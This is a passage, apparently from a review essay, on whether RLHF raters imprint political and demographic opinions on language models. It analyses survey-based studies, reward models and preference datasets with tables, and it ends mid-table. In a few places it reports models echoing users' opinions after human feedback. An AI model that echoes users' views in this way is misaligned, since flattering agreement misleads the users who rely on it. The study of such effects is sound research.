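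HUMAINE is a much larger test of whether different groups prefer different models. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), who work for the research platform Prolific, used it to recruit 23,404 people in the US and the UK for *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. Each participant chose a topic and wrote at least three messages, each sent to two anonymous models at once. They then picked the better model or declared a tie, overall and on four narrower criteria. The researchers filled 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. They used an extended Bradley–Terry model to estimate how each group would rank 28 language models, with separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics.

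Models' rankings varied most with age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, came first among Americans aged 18–34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK it fell from second to tenth.

A shift of 1.5 places out of 28 looks small, and it may be partly noise, since many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and a few votes could reorder them. But HUMAINE probably wouldn't have detected a preference for answers that match the rater's own politics, even if it were common. A language model classified 71.5% of the conversations as information seeking, and the most common subjects were health, sports, technology and cooking. HUMAINE's list of suggested subjects didn't include politics. On trust,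 ethics and safety, the criterion closest to people's values, participants declared a tie 65% of the time, compared with 10% when judging the overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that open-ended conversations don't consistently bring out these qualities.

The participants also compared whole models, which differ in tone, in length and in many other ways. They wrote the messages themselves, so a Republican who preferred a conservative answer might have been rewarding the model for agreeing with what he had just typed. Anthropic's data has the same ambiguity.

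Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found little variation between groups. They turned items from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 everyday dilemmas with two possible actions. In one, a manager whose team fears layoffs is just as frightened and must decide whether to admit it. Ten people judged each dilemma, from a pool of 550 who lived mostly in the US and the UK. For each age group, the table gives the average share of choices that favoured the action expressing the trait:

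| Trait | 18–34 | 35–44 | 45–54 | 55+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 51% | 50% | 48% | 48% |
| Emotion regulation | 48% | 46% | 48% | 51% |
| Empathy | 47% | 42% | 41% | 42% |
| Impulsiveness | 43% | 42% | 42% | 41% |

Men and women differed by two points at most, and raters from the US and England by four at most. The youngest raters exceeded the others on empathy by five or six points, the largest difference in the table. That would be too large to attribute to chance if the ratings were independent, but each person supplied about 40 ratings in all, so a few unusually empathetic young raters could account for it.

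These averages could hide disagreement about individual dilemmas. Suppose younger people favoured the assertive action at work and older people favoured it within the family. If half the dilemmas were of each kind, the two groups could have the same average. Taubenfeld and colleagues also don't break the results down by politics, and a dilemma about admitting fear to a team doesn't obviously divide people by political party.

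A more basic reason not to treat this result as evidence against self-agreement is that the study measured people's opinions directly. Participants chose between two short descriptions of an action, with no chatbot prose to influence them. The result bears on whether a rater pool's opinions depend on its demographics. For personal advice of this kind, a company that replaced its younger raters with older ones would probably get much the same opinions on average. The study did not test how far raters follow those opinions when they compare two written answers.

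### Why demographics are a poor proxy for belief

Strong self-agreement is compatible with small differences between demographic groups. Suppose 60% of younger raters and 40% of older raters favour a voting age of 16, and all raters follow their own opinions with b = 1. As in the earlier calculations, supporters then choose the answer favouring it 46 points more often than opponents do. But younger raters choose that answer 54.6% of the time and older raters 45.4%, a difference of only 9 points. If one comparison in twenty offers this kind of choice and the age groups otherwise agree, they differ by about half a point across the whole dataset.

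Age groups might also label answers differently even if nobody paid attention to the opinions in them, because older people might prefer shorter answers or a more formal tone. Many of HUMAINE's conversations were about health, sports and cooking, so this is at least as good an explanation of its age effect as a difference in values.

None of these studies measured what raters believed about a question and then checked which of two conflicting answers they preferred. HUMAINE recorded party affiliation, which is closer to belief than age is, but many people disagree with their party on some issues. The MTurk workers gave their opinions on the wall and on climate regulation, but they were judging misinformation rather than choosing between a chatbot's answers.

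Li and colleagues may have come closer in a 2024 study that compared human preferences with those of language models. According to Petrova and colleagues, it found that humans prioritise "stance-alignment" and are less sensitive to errors, while advanced models put more weight on correctness and harmlessness. If the preferred answers matched the stance in the user's message, the finding is evidence of user-matching. It would be evidence of self-agreement, and should count in favour of imprinting, only if the answers matched a belief that the rater held independently of the message.

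Petrova and colleagues also cite work by Hosking and colleagues, who found that assertive wording biases human feedback. Even raters who favour 18 might prefer an assertive answer for 16 to a hedged answer for 18 just because of the wording. An experiment on self-agreement would have to match the answers for assertiveness or include an assertive and a hedged version of each side.

Such an experiment needn't be expensive. If b is 1, fifteen or twenty independent labels from people on each side of the voting-age question would usually be enough to detect it. Detecting a b of 0.2 would take about 400 labels from each side, and an effect of that size could still shift a model noticeably under strong optimization.

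### Unstable labels

All of this assumes that a rater's opinions are stable enough to affect the labels consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this with PRISM and with PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They compared the scores that the same person gave to two nearly identical items and counted the pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (35.7%) were. The typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, far above the 19.9% for all pairs, presumably because a few people had many repeated pairs and scored them consistently.

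In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt, answer and model were identical each time. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, where the rater had no real preference to report. For example, one person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. The researchers classified another 14 as preferences that the rater had formed on the spot. One rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, and may have thought it balanced one time and evasive the other.

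Only one of the 44 cases seemed to reflect a real but unsettled opinion, and it is the most relevant to imprinting. The user had written that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, and the model agreed. The same rater scored that answer 63 one time and 85 another. Because the researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, the cases can't show how often people judge political answers consistently.

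Instability could dilute an imprint or distort it, depending on whether the unstable labels lean. The table returns to the pool that splits 70–30 in favour of 16 (answer A), with b = 1 and a model that started out even. It replaces some of the labels with labels from raters who have no view on the voting age:

| Labels from raters with no view | Labels for A | Answers for A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
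| None | 59.2% | 97.7% |
| 30%, choosing at random | 56.5% | 93.1% |
| 50%, choosing at random | 54.6% | 86.5% |
| 30%, choosing the answer for 18 four times in five | 47.5% | 26.6% |

Random labels do little to weaken the influence of raters' opinions on the model, because strong optimization amplifies any preference that remains. Even when half the labels are random, the model favours 16 in 86.5% of its answers. But suppose raters with no view tend to pick the answer for 18, perhaps because it sounds more cautious. If they supply 30% of the labels, the model would mostly argue for 18, even though 70% of the raters who have a view favour 16.

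Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators with above-average inconsistency rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers conclude that inconsistency isn't symmetric noise.

Part of that association may come from the scale. Someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to vary by 15 points, so people who give high ratings will tend to look more consistent. The effect may also be weaker in preference labels than in ratings. If a rater scores every answer 13 points lower than others do, the difference cancels when the rater compares two answers. Unstable raters would distort the comparison only if they marked one answer down more than the other.

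If inconsistent raters label more permissively because they hold more permissive views, a company that removed them would also remove an opinion from its pool. There is little sign that it would exclude one political side. Ghafouri and colleagues found that ideology, demographics and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency. They leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

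Consistency checks also miss raters who apply a criterion in their own way every time. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found the same problem with truthfulness. Some of PRISM's participants wanted claims with sources, some wanted the opinions of experts, and some wanted unpopular views. Suppose most answers that cite experts on the voting age also favour 16. A rater who equates truth with expert opinion would then keep choosing answers that favour 16, even if they would rather leave it at 18.

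## Survey comparisons of models before and after human feedback

Researchers can look for imprinting without knowing anything about the raters. They ask a model the same survey questions before and after tuning, then check whether its answers have moved closer to those of a particular group of people. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues made the best-known comparison of this kind in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). The models they tested are long out of date, but researchers still use their questions and score.

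### OpinionQA and its score

Santurkar and colleagues built a dataset called OpinionQA from 15 polls of Americans that the Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions on topics such as guns, race, privacy and family life, and shows how the public and 60 demographic groups answered each one.

The researchers gave the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Each prompt stopped where the letter of an option would come next, and the researchers recorded the probability the model gave each letter. They left out the option to refuse and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%, which gave them each model's opinion distribution for each question.

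Most of Pew's answer options run along a scale, so the researchers used a measure in which "a great deal" is closer to "a fair amount" than to "not at all". This measure, the 1-Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average number of steps that answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. They divided it by the largest possible distance and subtracted the result from 1, which gives a score between 0 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match. A model's score for a group is the average over all the questions.

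One of the questions asks how enthusiastic people are about driverless vehicles. The percentages here are invented:

| | Very | Somewhat | Not too | Not at all | Score against the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 10% | 30% | 35% | 25% | 1.00 |
| Model that always says "somewhat" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.68 |
| Model that always says "not too" | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Model that chooses at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.92 |

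To match the answers of the model that always answers "somewhat", 45% of the public would have to move one step and 25% two steps. That averages 0.95 steps out of three, so the score is 1 − 0.95/3, or 0.68. A model that always gives the public's most common answer scores slightly higher, and a model that chooses at random scores higher than both. A high score can therefore mean either that a model shares a group's opinions or that the model has no opinion and the group is divided.

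### From davinci to text-davinci-003

The comparison that drew the most attention was between davinci, the base version of GPT-3, and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RLHF. These are some of their scores:

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
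| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The tuned model moved away from every group in absolute terms, although Santurkar and colleagues describe a shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people. It moved least from liberals and high earners, so they ended up closest to it among the ideological and income groups. On a question with four ordered options, it moved about a sixth of the distance between adjacent options away from liberals and about a third away from the very conservative. Of all 60 groups, similarity to the model fell least for atheists (from 0.759 to 0.713) and most for people who had not finished high school (from 0.801 to 0.684).

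The scores are generally low. Each of the 60 groups matched the public as a whole better than any of the nine models did. On most topics, the models' answers matched the public's about as closely as Democrats' answers match Republicans' on climate change.

### Collapse onto single answers

The tuned model's answers moved away from everyone's largely because it stopped spreading its probability across the options. On a typical question, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% on one option. For instance, it gave over 99% probability to approving of Joe Biden, and no large group of people is that united. The odds rule predicts this sharpening under strong optimization.

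Santurkar and colleagues tested which ideological groups' most common answers text-davinci-003 had converged on. They adjusted each group's answers on contentious topics until almost all the weight fell on the most common one, then compared the result with the model's answers. By this measure, the model came close to liberals and moderates. The researchers warn that comparing only the most common answers would make the model seem highly representative of Democrats, even though it has lost the variety of opinion among them.

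Adopting the liberal majority's view is different from adopting the national majority's view. Suppose 55% of the country opposes a policy and 70% of liberals support it. A model that collapses onto the national majority's view will give answers opposing the policy almost every time, while one that collapses onto the liberal majority's view will give answers supporting it almost every time. Both models' answers leave out a large minority of the group they match, but only the second model's answers contradict the view of most of the country.

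The scores in the table can't fully separate these two cases. Suppose 80% of liberals, 40% of conservatives and 60% of the country hold view A, and the model at first gives A 60% of the time, scoring 0.8 for both groups. If it later always gives A, it still scores 0.8 for liberals but only 0.4 for conservatives, even though it has only moved towards the national majority's answer. The effect reverses on questions where the majority agrees with conservatives. A lean towards liberals over 1,498 questions therefore means either that the model tends to pick their answer or that Pew asked more questions on which the majority agrees with them. The comparison with sharpened answers helps a little, but moderates' most common answer will often be the nation's too.

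### Models that answer almost at random

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, doubt that such scores measure opinions. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US Census Bureau survey on topics such as education, health insurance and income. All the models showed a bias related to the letter A, and small ones often picked A whichever answer it labelled. When the researchers averaged over different orders of the options to cancel this bias, the base models spread their answers almost evenly across the options on every question. Tuned models varied more from question to question, but even GPT-4's answers were closer to an even spread than to the census responses on 19 of the 25 questions.

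A model that spreads its answers evenly across the options will seem to represent whichever group has the most divided opinions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern when they repeated the analysis on the Pew polls. Base models had scored best with low earners, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, the groups whose answers were closest to an even spread. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models seemed to represent badly, had the least evenly spread answers in their demographic categories. The researchers suggest that the reported shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people could also be an artifact.

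The apparent shift towards high earners' opinions after tuning seems quite likely to come from the model picking the more popular answer more often. Suppose low earners split 55–45 on a question and high earners split 70–30 in the same direction. A model that answers at random scores 0.95 for similarity to low earners and 0.80 for similarity to high earners. If tuning makes it always pick the more popular answer, the scores become 0.55 and 0.70. The model now looks closer to high earners, although nothing in its training favoured their opinions.

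The objection is weaker for ideology. davinci scored almost the same with liberals (0.774) and conservatives (0.773). If it was answering roughly at random, the two groups' answers must be about equally spread out, and a loss of randomness alone shouldn't make the model match one group better than the other. Yet the tuned model scored 0.721 with liberals and 0.683 with conservatives. Something made it more likely to choose answers that liberals favor, even if some of those were just the majority's answers.

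Santurkar and colleagues also tested for order effects by shuffling the options once for each question. All the scores fell slightly, but the ranking of groups stayed largely the same. One shuffle doesn't remove a preference for the letter A on any single question, but over 1,498 questions A would land on liberal and conservative answers about equally often, so letter bias is a poor explanation for the ideological gap. The pattern that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found also had exceptions. Before they adjusted for order, the scores of three of the larger tuned models (Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models) did not simply follow how divided each group was.

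### Do the groups match the raters?

Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups whose opinions are closest to those of OpenAI's tuned models resemble the contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT, who were mostly young and had degrees. They add in a footnote that this resemblance can't show where the opinions came from, because OpenAI has not disclosed the datasets or raters behind its production systems.

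The model's shift in opinions only partly matches the demographics of OpenAI's raters. Education fits, since text-davinci-003 moved away less from people with postgraduate degrees (0.059) than from any other educational group. Age does not fit, because the model's score fell by 0.095 for Americans aged 18–29 but by only 0.072 for those aged 65 or over, the smallest drop of any age group, even though OpenAI had almost no raters that old. Income can't be compared because the published survey of contractors did not report it. The model's answers on religion were also closer to those of conservatives. The contractors, many of whom were Filipino or Bangladeshi, could well have been liberal on some issues and devout on others, but nobody asked them about their faith.

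AI21's models offer another check, because a different company tuned them. The paper describes AI21's tuned model, j1-grande-v2-beta, as similar to base models, and in absolute terms it is. Its score for liberals barely moved (0.786 to 0.788), and it stayed closest to moderates and low earners. But the difference between its scores for opposing groups changed in much the same way as in OpenAI's models. The table subtracts one group's score from the other's, so a positive number means that the model is closer to the group named first:

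| Model | Tuning | Liberal minus conservative | Democrat minus Republican | $100,000 or more minus under $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | None | +0.001 | +0.012 | −0.024 |
| text-davinci-001 | Supervised | +0.008 | +0.011 | −0.006 |
| text-davinci-002 | Supervised | +0.019 | +0.020 | +0.006 |
| text-davinci-003 | RLHF | +0.038 | +0.039 | +0.016 |
| j1-grande | None reported | −0.014 | −0.005 | −0.031 |
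| j1-grande-v2-beta | Instruction tuning | +0.008 | +0.019 | −0.023 |

The party gap moved by 0.027 between davinci and text-davinci-003, and by 0.024 between AI21's two models. AI21 may have hired raters with politics similar to those of OpenAI's raters, or training in following instructions may tend to push a model this way whoever the raters are. Both changes are small enough to call for some caution, since the party gap varies by 0.017 among the four base models that had no human feedback.

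### Training without reinforcement learning

text-davinci-002 already had half of text-davinci-003's ideological gap, so it matters how OpenAI trained it. Many people assumed for months that the answer was RLHF. OpenAI had announced that it used RLHF to make its models safer and more helpful, and that the resulting InstructGPT models were now the default in its API. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a sidenote to the announcement, which said that the deployed versions used the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different training method".

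OpenAI later explained in an index of its models that it had fine-tuned text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 on answers that people wrote and on model answers that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Only text-davinci-003 was trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* cites the index and gives the same account of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Part of the lean therefore appeared without reinforcement learning, so supervised fine-tuning is a possible alternative cause.

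Raters still had a part in text-davinci-002's opinions. If a model wrote equal numbers of answers for a voting age of 16 and for 18, and raters gave top marks to 12% of the first group and 10% of the second, then 54.5% of the top-rated answers would favour 16. A model trained to imitate those answers would pick up the same lean, but without the amplification that a small beta adds. The discussion under the post also cites Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, as saying that the rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. If any of those earlier models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have copied its opinions from them.

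The models also differ in their base models. text-davinci-001 belonged to the GPT-3 family, but OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on a newer model, code-davinci-002, and then improved text-davinci-002 to make text-davinci-003. Comparing davinci with text-davinci-003 therefore mixes the effects of tuning with those of new pretraining. Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 comes closer to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning, and the liberal–conservative gap doubled between them, from 0.019 to 0.038. This is suggestive at best, because OpenAI could have changed the data at the same time.

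### More human feedback, and opinion outside the United States

A better design keeps the model fixed and varies the amount of RLHF, as Perez and colleagues did at Anthropic in 2022. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) write in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* that these models expressed stronger political views and echoed users' opinions more after RLHF. Santurkar and colleagues add that some of the strong views, such as those on gun rights, were typical of the political left. The stronger views would be consistent with imprinting, and the echoing is user-matching.

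*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), another Anthropic study, got a different result for national opinion. It took 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey and compared a model's answers with the average answers in each country. The model, which Anthropic had trained with RLHF and Constitutional AI, gave answers most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

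The model's opinions seemed to match those of its raters, who were mainly North American. But when the researchers varied the amount of RLHF, they were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. If the raters had pulled the model towards American opinion, more of their feedback should have pulled it further. The model may have been close to American opinion already, because most of its pretraining text was in English. Comparing whole countries would also miss a shift from one side of American politics to the other.

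Durmus and colleagues describe the raters' demographics as roughly matching the US Census. The labels may not have been as representative, since about 20 workers produced most of Anthropic's early preference data. Even a perfectly representative pool wouldn't have guaranteed representative answers. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model assigned a probability of 1.35% to the economy, which 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose. The model put nearly all its probability on the more common American answer, much as text-davinci-003 did.

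Ryan and colleagues compared models at several stages of training, using the 245 of these questions that people in seven countries had all answered. They measured how much closer each model was to American opinion than to opinion elsewhere. For the move from Llama 2, a base model with 7 billion parameters, to the chat version that Meta made from it, the results were:

| Compared with | Llama 2 | Llama 2 Chat |
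|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3% | 4.5% |
| China | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| Nigeria | −2.5% | 3.5% |

The base model's answers were closer to those of Nigerians than Americans, and the reverse was true of the chat model. Similarity to Germans and Australians did not change significantly. The other chat models showed similar trends, which is hard to explain if models simply absorb the opinions of their raters, because Llama 2 Chat was the only one of the four whose preference labels came from people. The labels for the other three (Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr) came from GPT-4. GPT-4 was itself trained on human feedback, so raters' opinions might have reached these models indirectly, but the shift clearly did not require a new pool of raters.

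The objection about near-random answers applies here too. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues analysed the full set of international questions and again found that models most closely matched the populations whose answers were most evenly spread. Llama 2 may have matched Nigeria closely only because Nigerians were more divided on these 245 questions. If so, some of the apparent move towards America is due to the chat model's answers being less evenly spread.

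Ryan and colleagues also examined whether a reward model's opinions about countries carry over to the language model trained with it. They collected 554 questions from Reddit about countries, such as which has the best flag, and had Starling's reward model score every country as an answer. The resulting ranking resembled US opinion. On the countries that Gallup asks US adults about, it correlated at 0.926 with Gallup's results for 2017 and 0.849 with those for 2023. But the language model that the developers had trained with this reward model did not pick up the ranking and still ordered countries much as its base model, Mistral, did.

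The researchers think questions about countries probably didn't come up in preference training, so the reward model was never used to correct the answers. If that's right, the finished model may not pick up even a strong bias in the reward model on subjects that the training prompts leave out. However, they measured the language model's ranking by the probability it assigned to each sentence, which also depends on how often a country's name appears in text.

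### Forced choices and free text

People rarely ask a chatbot multiple-choice questions. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined how much this matters for the Political Compass Test, which asks respondents to agree or disagree with 62 statements and has no neutral option. They found 12 earlier papers that gave the test to language models, 10 of which used prompts meant to force a choice.

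The researchers gave ten tuned models the options without requiring them to choose one. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never made a valid choice, while a version of Mistral made one most often, 75.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 95 stressed that the model couldn't hold an opinion, 63 contained arguments for both sides, and 22 contained arguments for only one. GPT-4 still didn't choose an option when the prompt claimed that the user would lose his job and his grandmother would die.

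A model made to choose a survey option may answer differently than it would in its own words, which is a serious problem for comparisons before and after tuning. Santurkar and colleagues did not press their models to choose, but they counted only the probabilities of the option letters, which has a similar effect because it ignores whatever else the model might have written. For some of the models, the options together received as little as 30% of the probability on average. A tuned model that would normally set out both sides can still favour one letter, and a change in that letter is weak evidence about what users will read.

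The wording of the prompt also affected the answers. Röttger and colleagues rephrased its opening in ten ways, for example asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". The version of GPT-3.5 they tested gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 14. Each model's two most distant results were further apart than the test's 2020 placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Answers changed again when the models could write freely. The researchers recommend testing models in the way people will use them and limiting claims about their opinions to the settings tested.

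Both models stayed in the test's left-libertarian quarter under all ten wordings, so defenders of these tests can point out that the direction of the models' answers was much steadier than their exact position. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends its use of the Political Compass on similar grounds, citing 2024 work by Rozado that found biases in the same direction across many questionnaires. It concedes that a fixed choice leaves out much of what a model might say. Agreement between questionnaires can't fully answer that objection, because they may all force the model to choose.

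Evidence from conversation is more useful than evidence from multiple-choice surveys. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through 20 role-played scenarios in four stages and scored their politics from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much that this was not significantly different from zero. No model moved more than 8.5 points from the first stage to the last. The lean to the left therefore also appears outside multiple-choice tests. One of the seven, listed as Qwen Base, averaged 25.7. If "Base" means a version without tuning, that model leaned left before any preference labels could have moved it.

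### Newer base and tuned models

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base versions of their current models, so recent comparisons have to rely on open models. The clearest continuity with text-davinci-003 is the collapse onto single answers. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) put 1,222 yes-or-no political questions to several models and reports the average probability of "yes" and how widely it varied between questions:

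| Model | Average probability of "yes" | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, base | 57.8% | 23.3 |
| Llama 8B, tuned | 44.4% | 38.0 |
| Llama 70B, base | 55.2% | 9.0 |
| Llama 70B, tuned | 50.4% | 41.0 |

A model that answered every question with complete certainty, yes to half and no to half, would have a standard deviation of 50, and the tuned 70B model is not far from that. The base model stays near 55% on nearly every question, which is close to having no opinion, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues would expect. Tuning here mainly made the model's answers more certain rather than shifting an existing view, and survey scores describe that kind of change badly. OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was an exception. Its base version answered no to all 1,222 questions, and its tuned version answered no to all but 66.

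Tuning can also make a model less likely to take sides. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compares base and tuned versions of three open models, using politicians' social media posts. The share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. The paper suggests that developers may be training for neutrality. In 2023, by contrast, davinci put 13.7% of its probability on refusing to answer Pew's questions, and text-davinci-003 put only 2.0%. Refusals differ from neutral answers, but an audit that excludes a current model's neutral answers could easily miss the main effect of tuning.

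The effect on how consistently the models took a stance varied by model. With neutral answers excluded, the paper's measure of agreement hardly changed for Gemma (67.8% to 68.2%) and rose for Qwen (63.0% to 70.3%). The measure does not show which side the answers favoured.

The best recent figure for the partisan gap comes from *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on almost the same set of Pew questions with the same kind of score. GPT-4.1 was 0.047 closer to Democrats than to Republicans, compared with 0.039 for text-davinci-003, so the much newer tuned model had about the same lean. Without the base version of GPT-4.1, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of that lean came from human feedback.

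The models' political lean could have come from the pretraining text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) examined open models with public training data and found between 1.7 and 2.7 times as much politically aligned content in the pretraining data as in the data for later stages. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the training data correlated strongly with those the models expressed (r = 0.88). This is consistent with models mostly learning their politics before any rater sees them. But eight issues is a small sample, and the correlation shows only that the models leaned furthest on the issues where the data did. The correlation would have been the same if preference training had moved a model equally far to the left on all eight.

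## Opinions measured inside reward models and preference datasets

Researchers who survey a finished assistant can't easily separate its raters' influence from other causes. Its reward model reflects the raters' opinions more directly because developers fit it to the preference labels. A reward model also can't refuse a question, because it only outputs a score. To test whether it favours a voting age of 16 or 18, a researcher can have it score an answer supporting each and subtract one score from the other.

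The main weakness of this approach is that some of a reward model's lean may come from pretraining rather than from raters. Developers usually build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and adding an output layer that produces the score.

### Survey questions put to seven reward models

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on 493 of the Pew questions in OpinionQA. Each input contained a question, its list of options and one option as the answer, so a question with four options produced four rewards. Elle turned these into an opinion distribution with a formula called softmax:

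share of option c = e^(r(c)) / (sum of e^(r) over all the options)

This is also the policy that RLHF would reach at a beta of 1 if the starting model were equally likely to pick any option. Elle compared the distributions with the answers of 60 demographic groups, using the alignment score from Santurkar and colleagues.

The seven models ranked the groups in a similar order. The average Spearman correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. According to Elle, the models aligned best with people from the American South who had less formal education. They also aligned well with people with incomes under $30,000 and poorly with people at the ideological extremes.

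A Friedman test, which checks whether some groups consistently rank higher than others, gave a statistic of 295.7 (p < 0.001). This isn't separate evidence. With seven models and 60 groups the statistic can't exceed 413, and a value of 295.7 implies an average Spearman correlation of 0.67, so the two figures express the same result. (The appendix gives the same statistic for PRISM, but the arithmetic fits OpinionQA.)

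The models agreed much more on some demographic categories than on others. The correlation was 0.91 for income and 0.83 for political party, but only 0.45 for region and 0.42 for education. The result about less educated Southerners therefore rests on two categories with fairly weak agreement.

Softmax also makes the results depend on the scale of the rewards, which is arbitrary. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, give a striking example. They scored sentences about various occupations that differed only in the gender of a pronoun. The average size of the gap was 0.002 points for one reward model and 26.975 for another, which they attribute to the second model's unbounded scale. The next table shows what such differences could do to Elle's measure, using the invented public from the earlier question about driverless vehicles:

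| Rewards for the four options | Very | Somewhat | Not too | Not at all | Score against the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 29% | 26% | 24% | 21% | 0.88 |
| 6, 4, 2, 0 | 86% | 12% | 2% | 0% | 0.47 |

The only difference between the two models is that the second one's rewards are 20 times as large, so both rank the options in the same order. Differences in scale may partly explain why Elle found that overall alignment depended mostly on the choice of model. On PRISM, overall alignment ranged from 0.732 to 0.930.

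A model with small reward gaps gives every option nearly equal probability, so it will seem closest to whichever groups are most divided, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found for base models. Elle did not compare the reward models with one that rewards every option equally. Low earners and people with little schooling also scored well with the base model davinci, so seven reward models with small reward gaps could show the same pattern across groups even if they had learned nothing in common from their raters.

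Elle argues that relative alignment matters more than absolute alignment, because reward models that rank answers identically will produce the same language model. This is true if the developer keeps only the highest-scoring answer, but with a KL penalty, the size of the gaps between scores matters too.

Elle also added a description to the prompt, such as a statement of liberal or conservative views, to see whether the rewards would move towards the described group's answers. The effect sizes were small (0.06 to 0.15), and most models matched the groups better without the description. This gives little sign that the models favour answers that match a user's views, but the descriptions covered the person answering the question rather than a user asking it.

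### Left and right statements in pairs

An earlier study seems to contradict Elle's. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, as similar as possible in style and length. Three open reward models, from RAFT, OpenAssistant and UltraRM, then scored the statements.

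All three models gave the left-leaning statements a higher average reward, and the gap, measured in standard deviations, grew with model size. Three gaps would increase with size by chance one time in six, and the models also had different training data, so the trend alone is weak evidence that size widens the gap.

Fulay and colleagues then estimated the lean on each topic with a regression. They did the same for a second set of reward models, which they had trained only to tell true statements from false ones. The table adds each topic's coefficient to the overall lean, so a negative number means that left-leaning statements got higher rewards. The two columns may be on different scales, so only the signs and the order within a column are comparable:

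| Topic | Ordinary reward models | Models trained on truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.371 | −0.066 |
| Animal rights | −1.359 | −0.013 |
| Renewable energy | −0.860 | −0.111 |
| Labour unions | −0.669 | −0.232 |
| Death penalty | −0.483 | +0.151 |
| Taxation | +0.125 | +0.031 |

Taxation was the only one of the 15 listed topics on which the ordinary models leaned right. By a rough calculation from the published figures, that lean is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be zero. It is still very different from the lean on climate change. If a rater pool produced this pattern, its members were either much less left-wing on taxes than on climate change, or much less inclined to reward answers about taxes for matching their own views.

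### Why the two studies disagree

Differences in training data can't fully explain the disagreement, because both studies tested the same 13-billion-parameter version of UltraRM. Elle found that groups ranked similarly across all seven models, and Fulay and colleagues found that UltraRM had the strongest left lean of the three models they tested.

Both results can be true of one model, because the studies measured different things. Fulay and colleagues measured which side gets the higher reward, while Elle measured how close the whole distribution is to a group's answers. Suppose a question has a left and a right option. Liberals choose the left one 85% of the time and less educated Southerners 45% of the time (both figures are invented). A reward model favours the left option by 0.2 points:

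| | Left option | Score against liberals | Score against Southerners |
|---|---|---|---|
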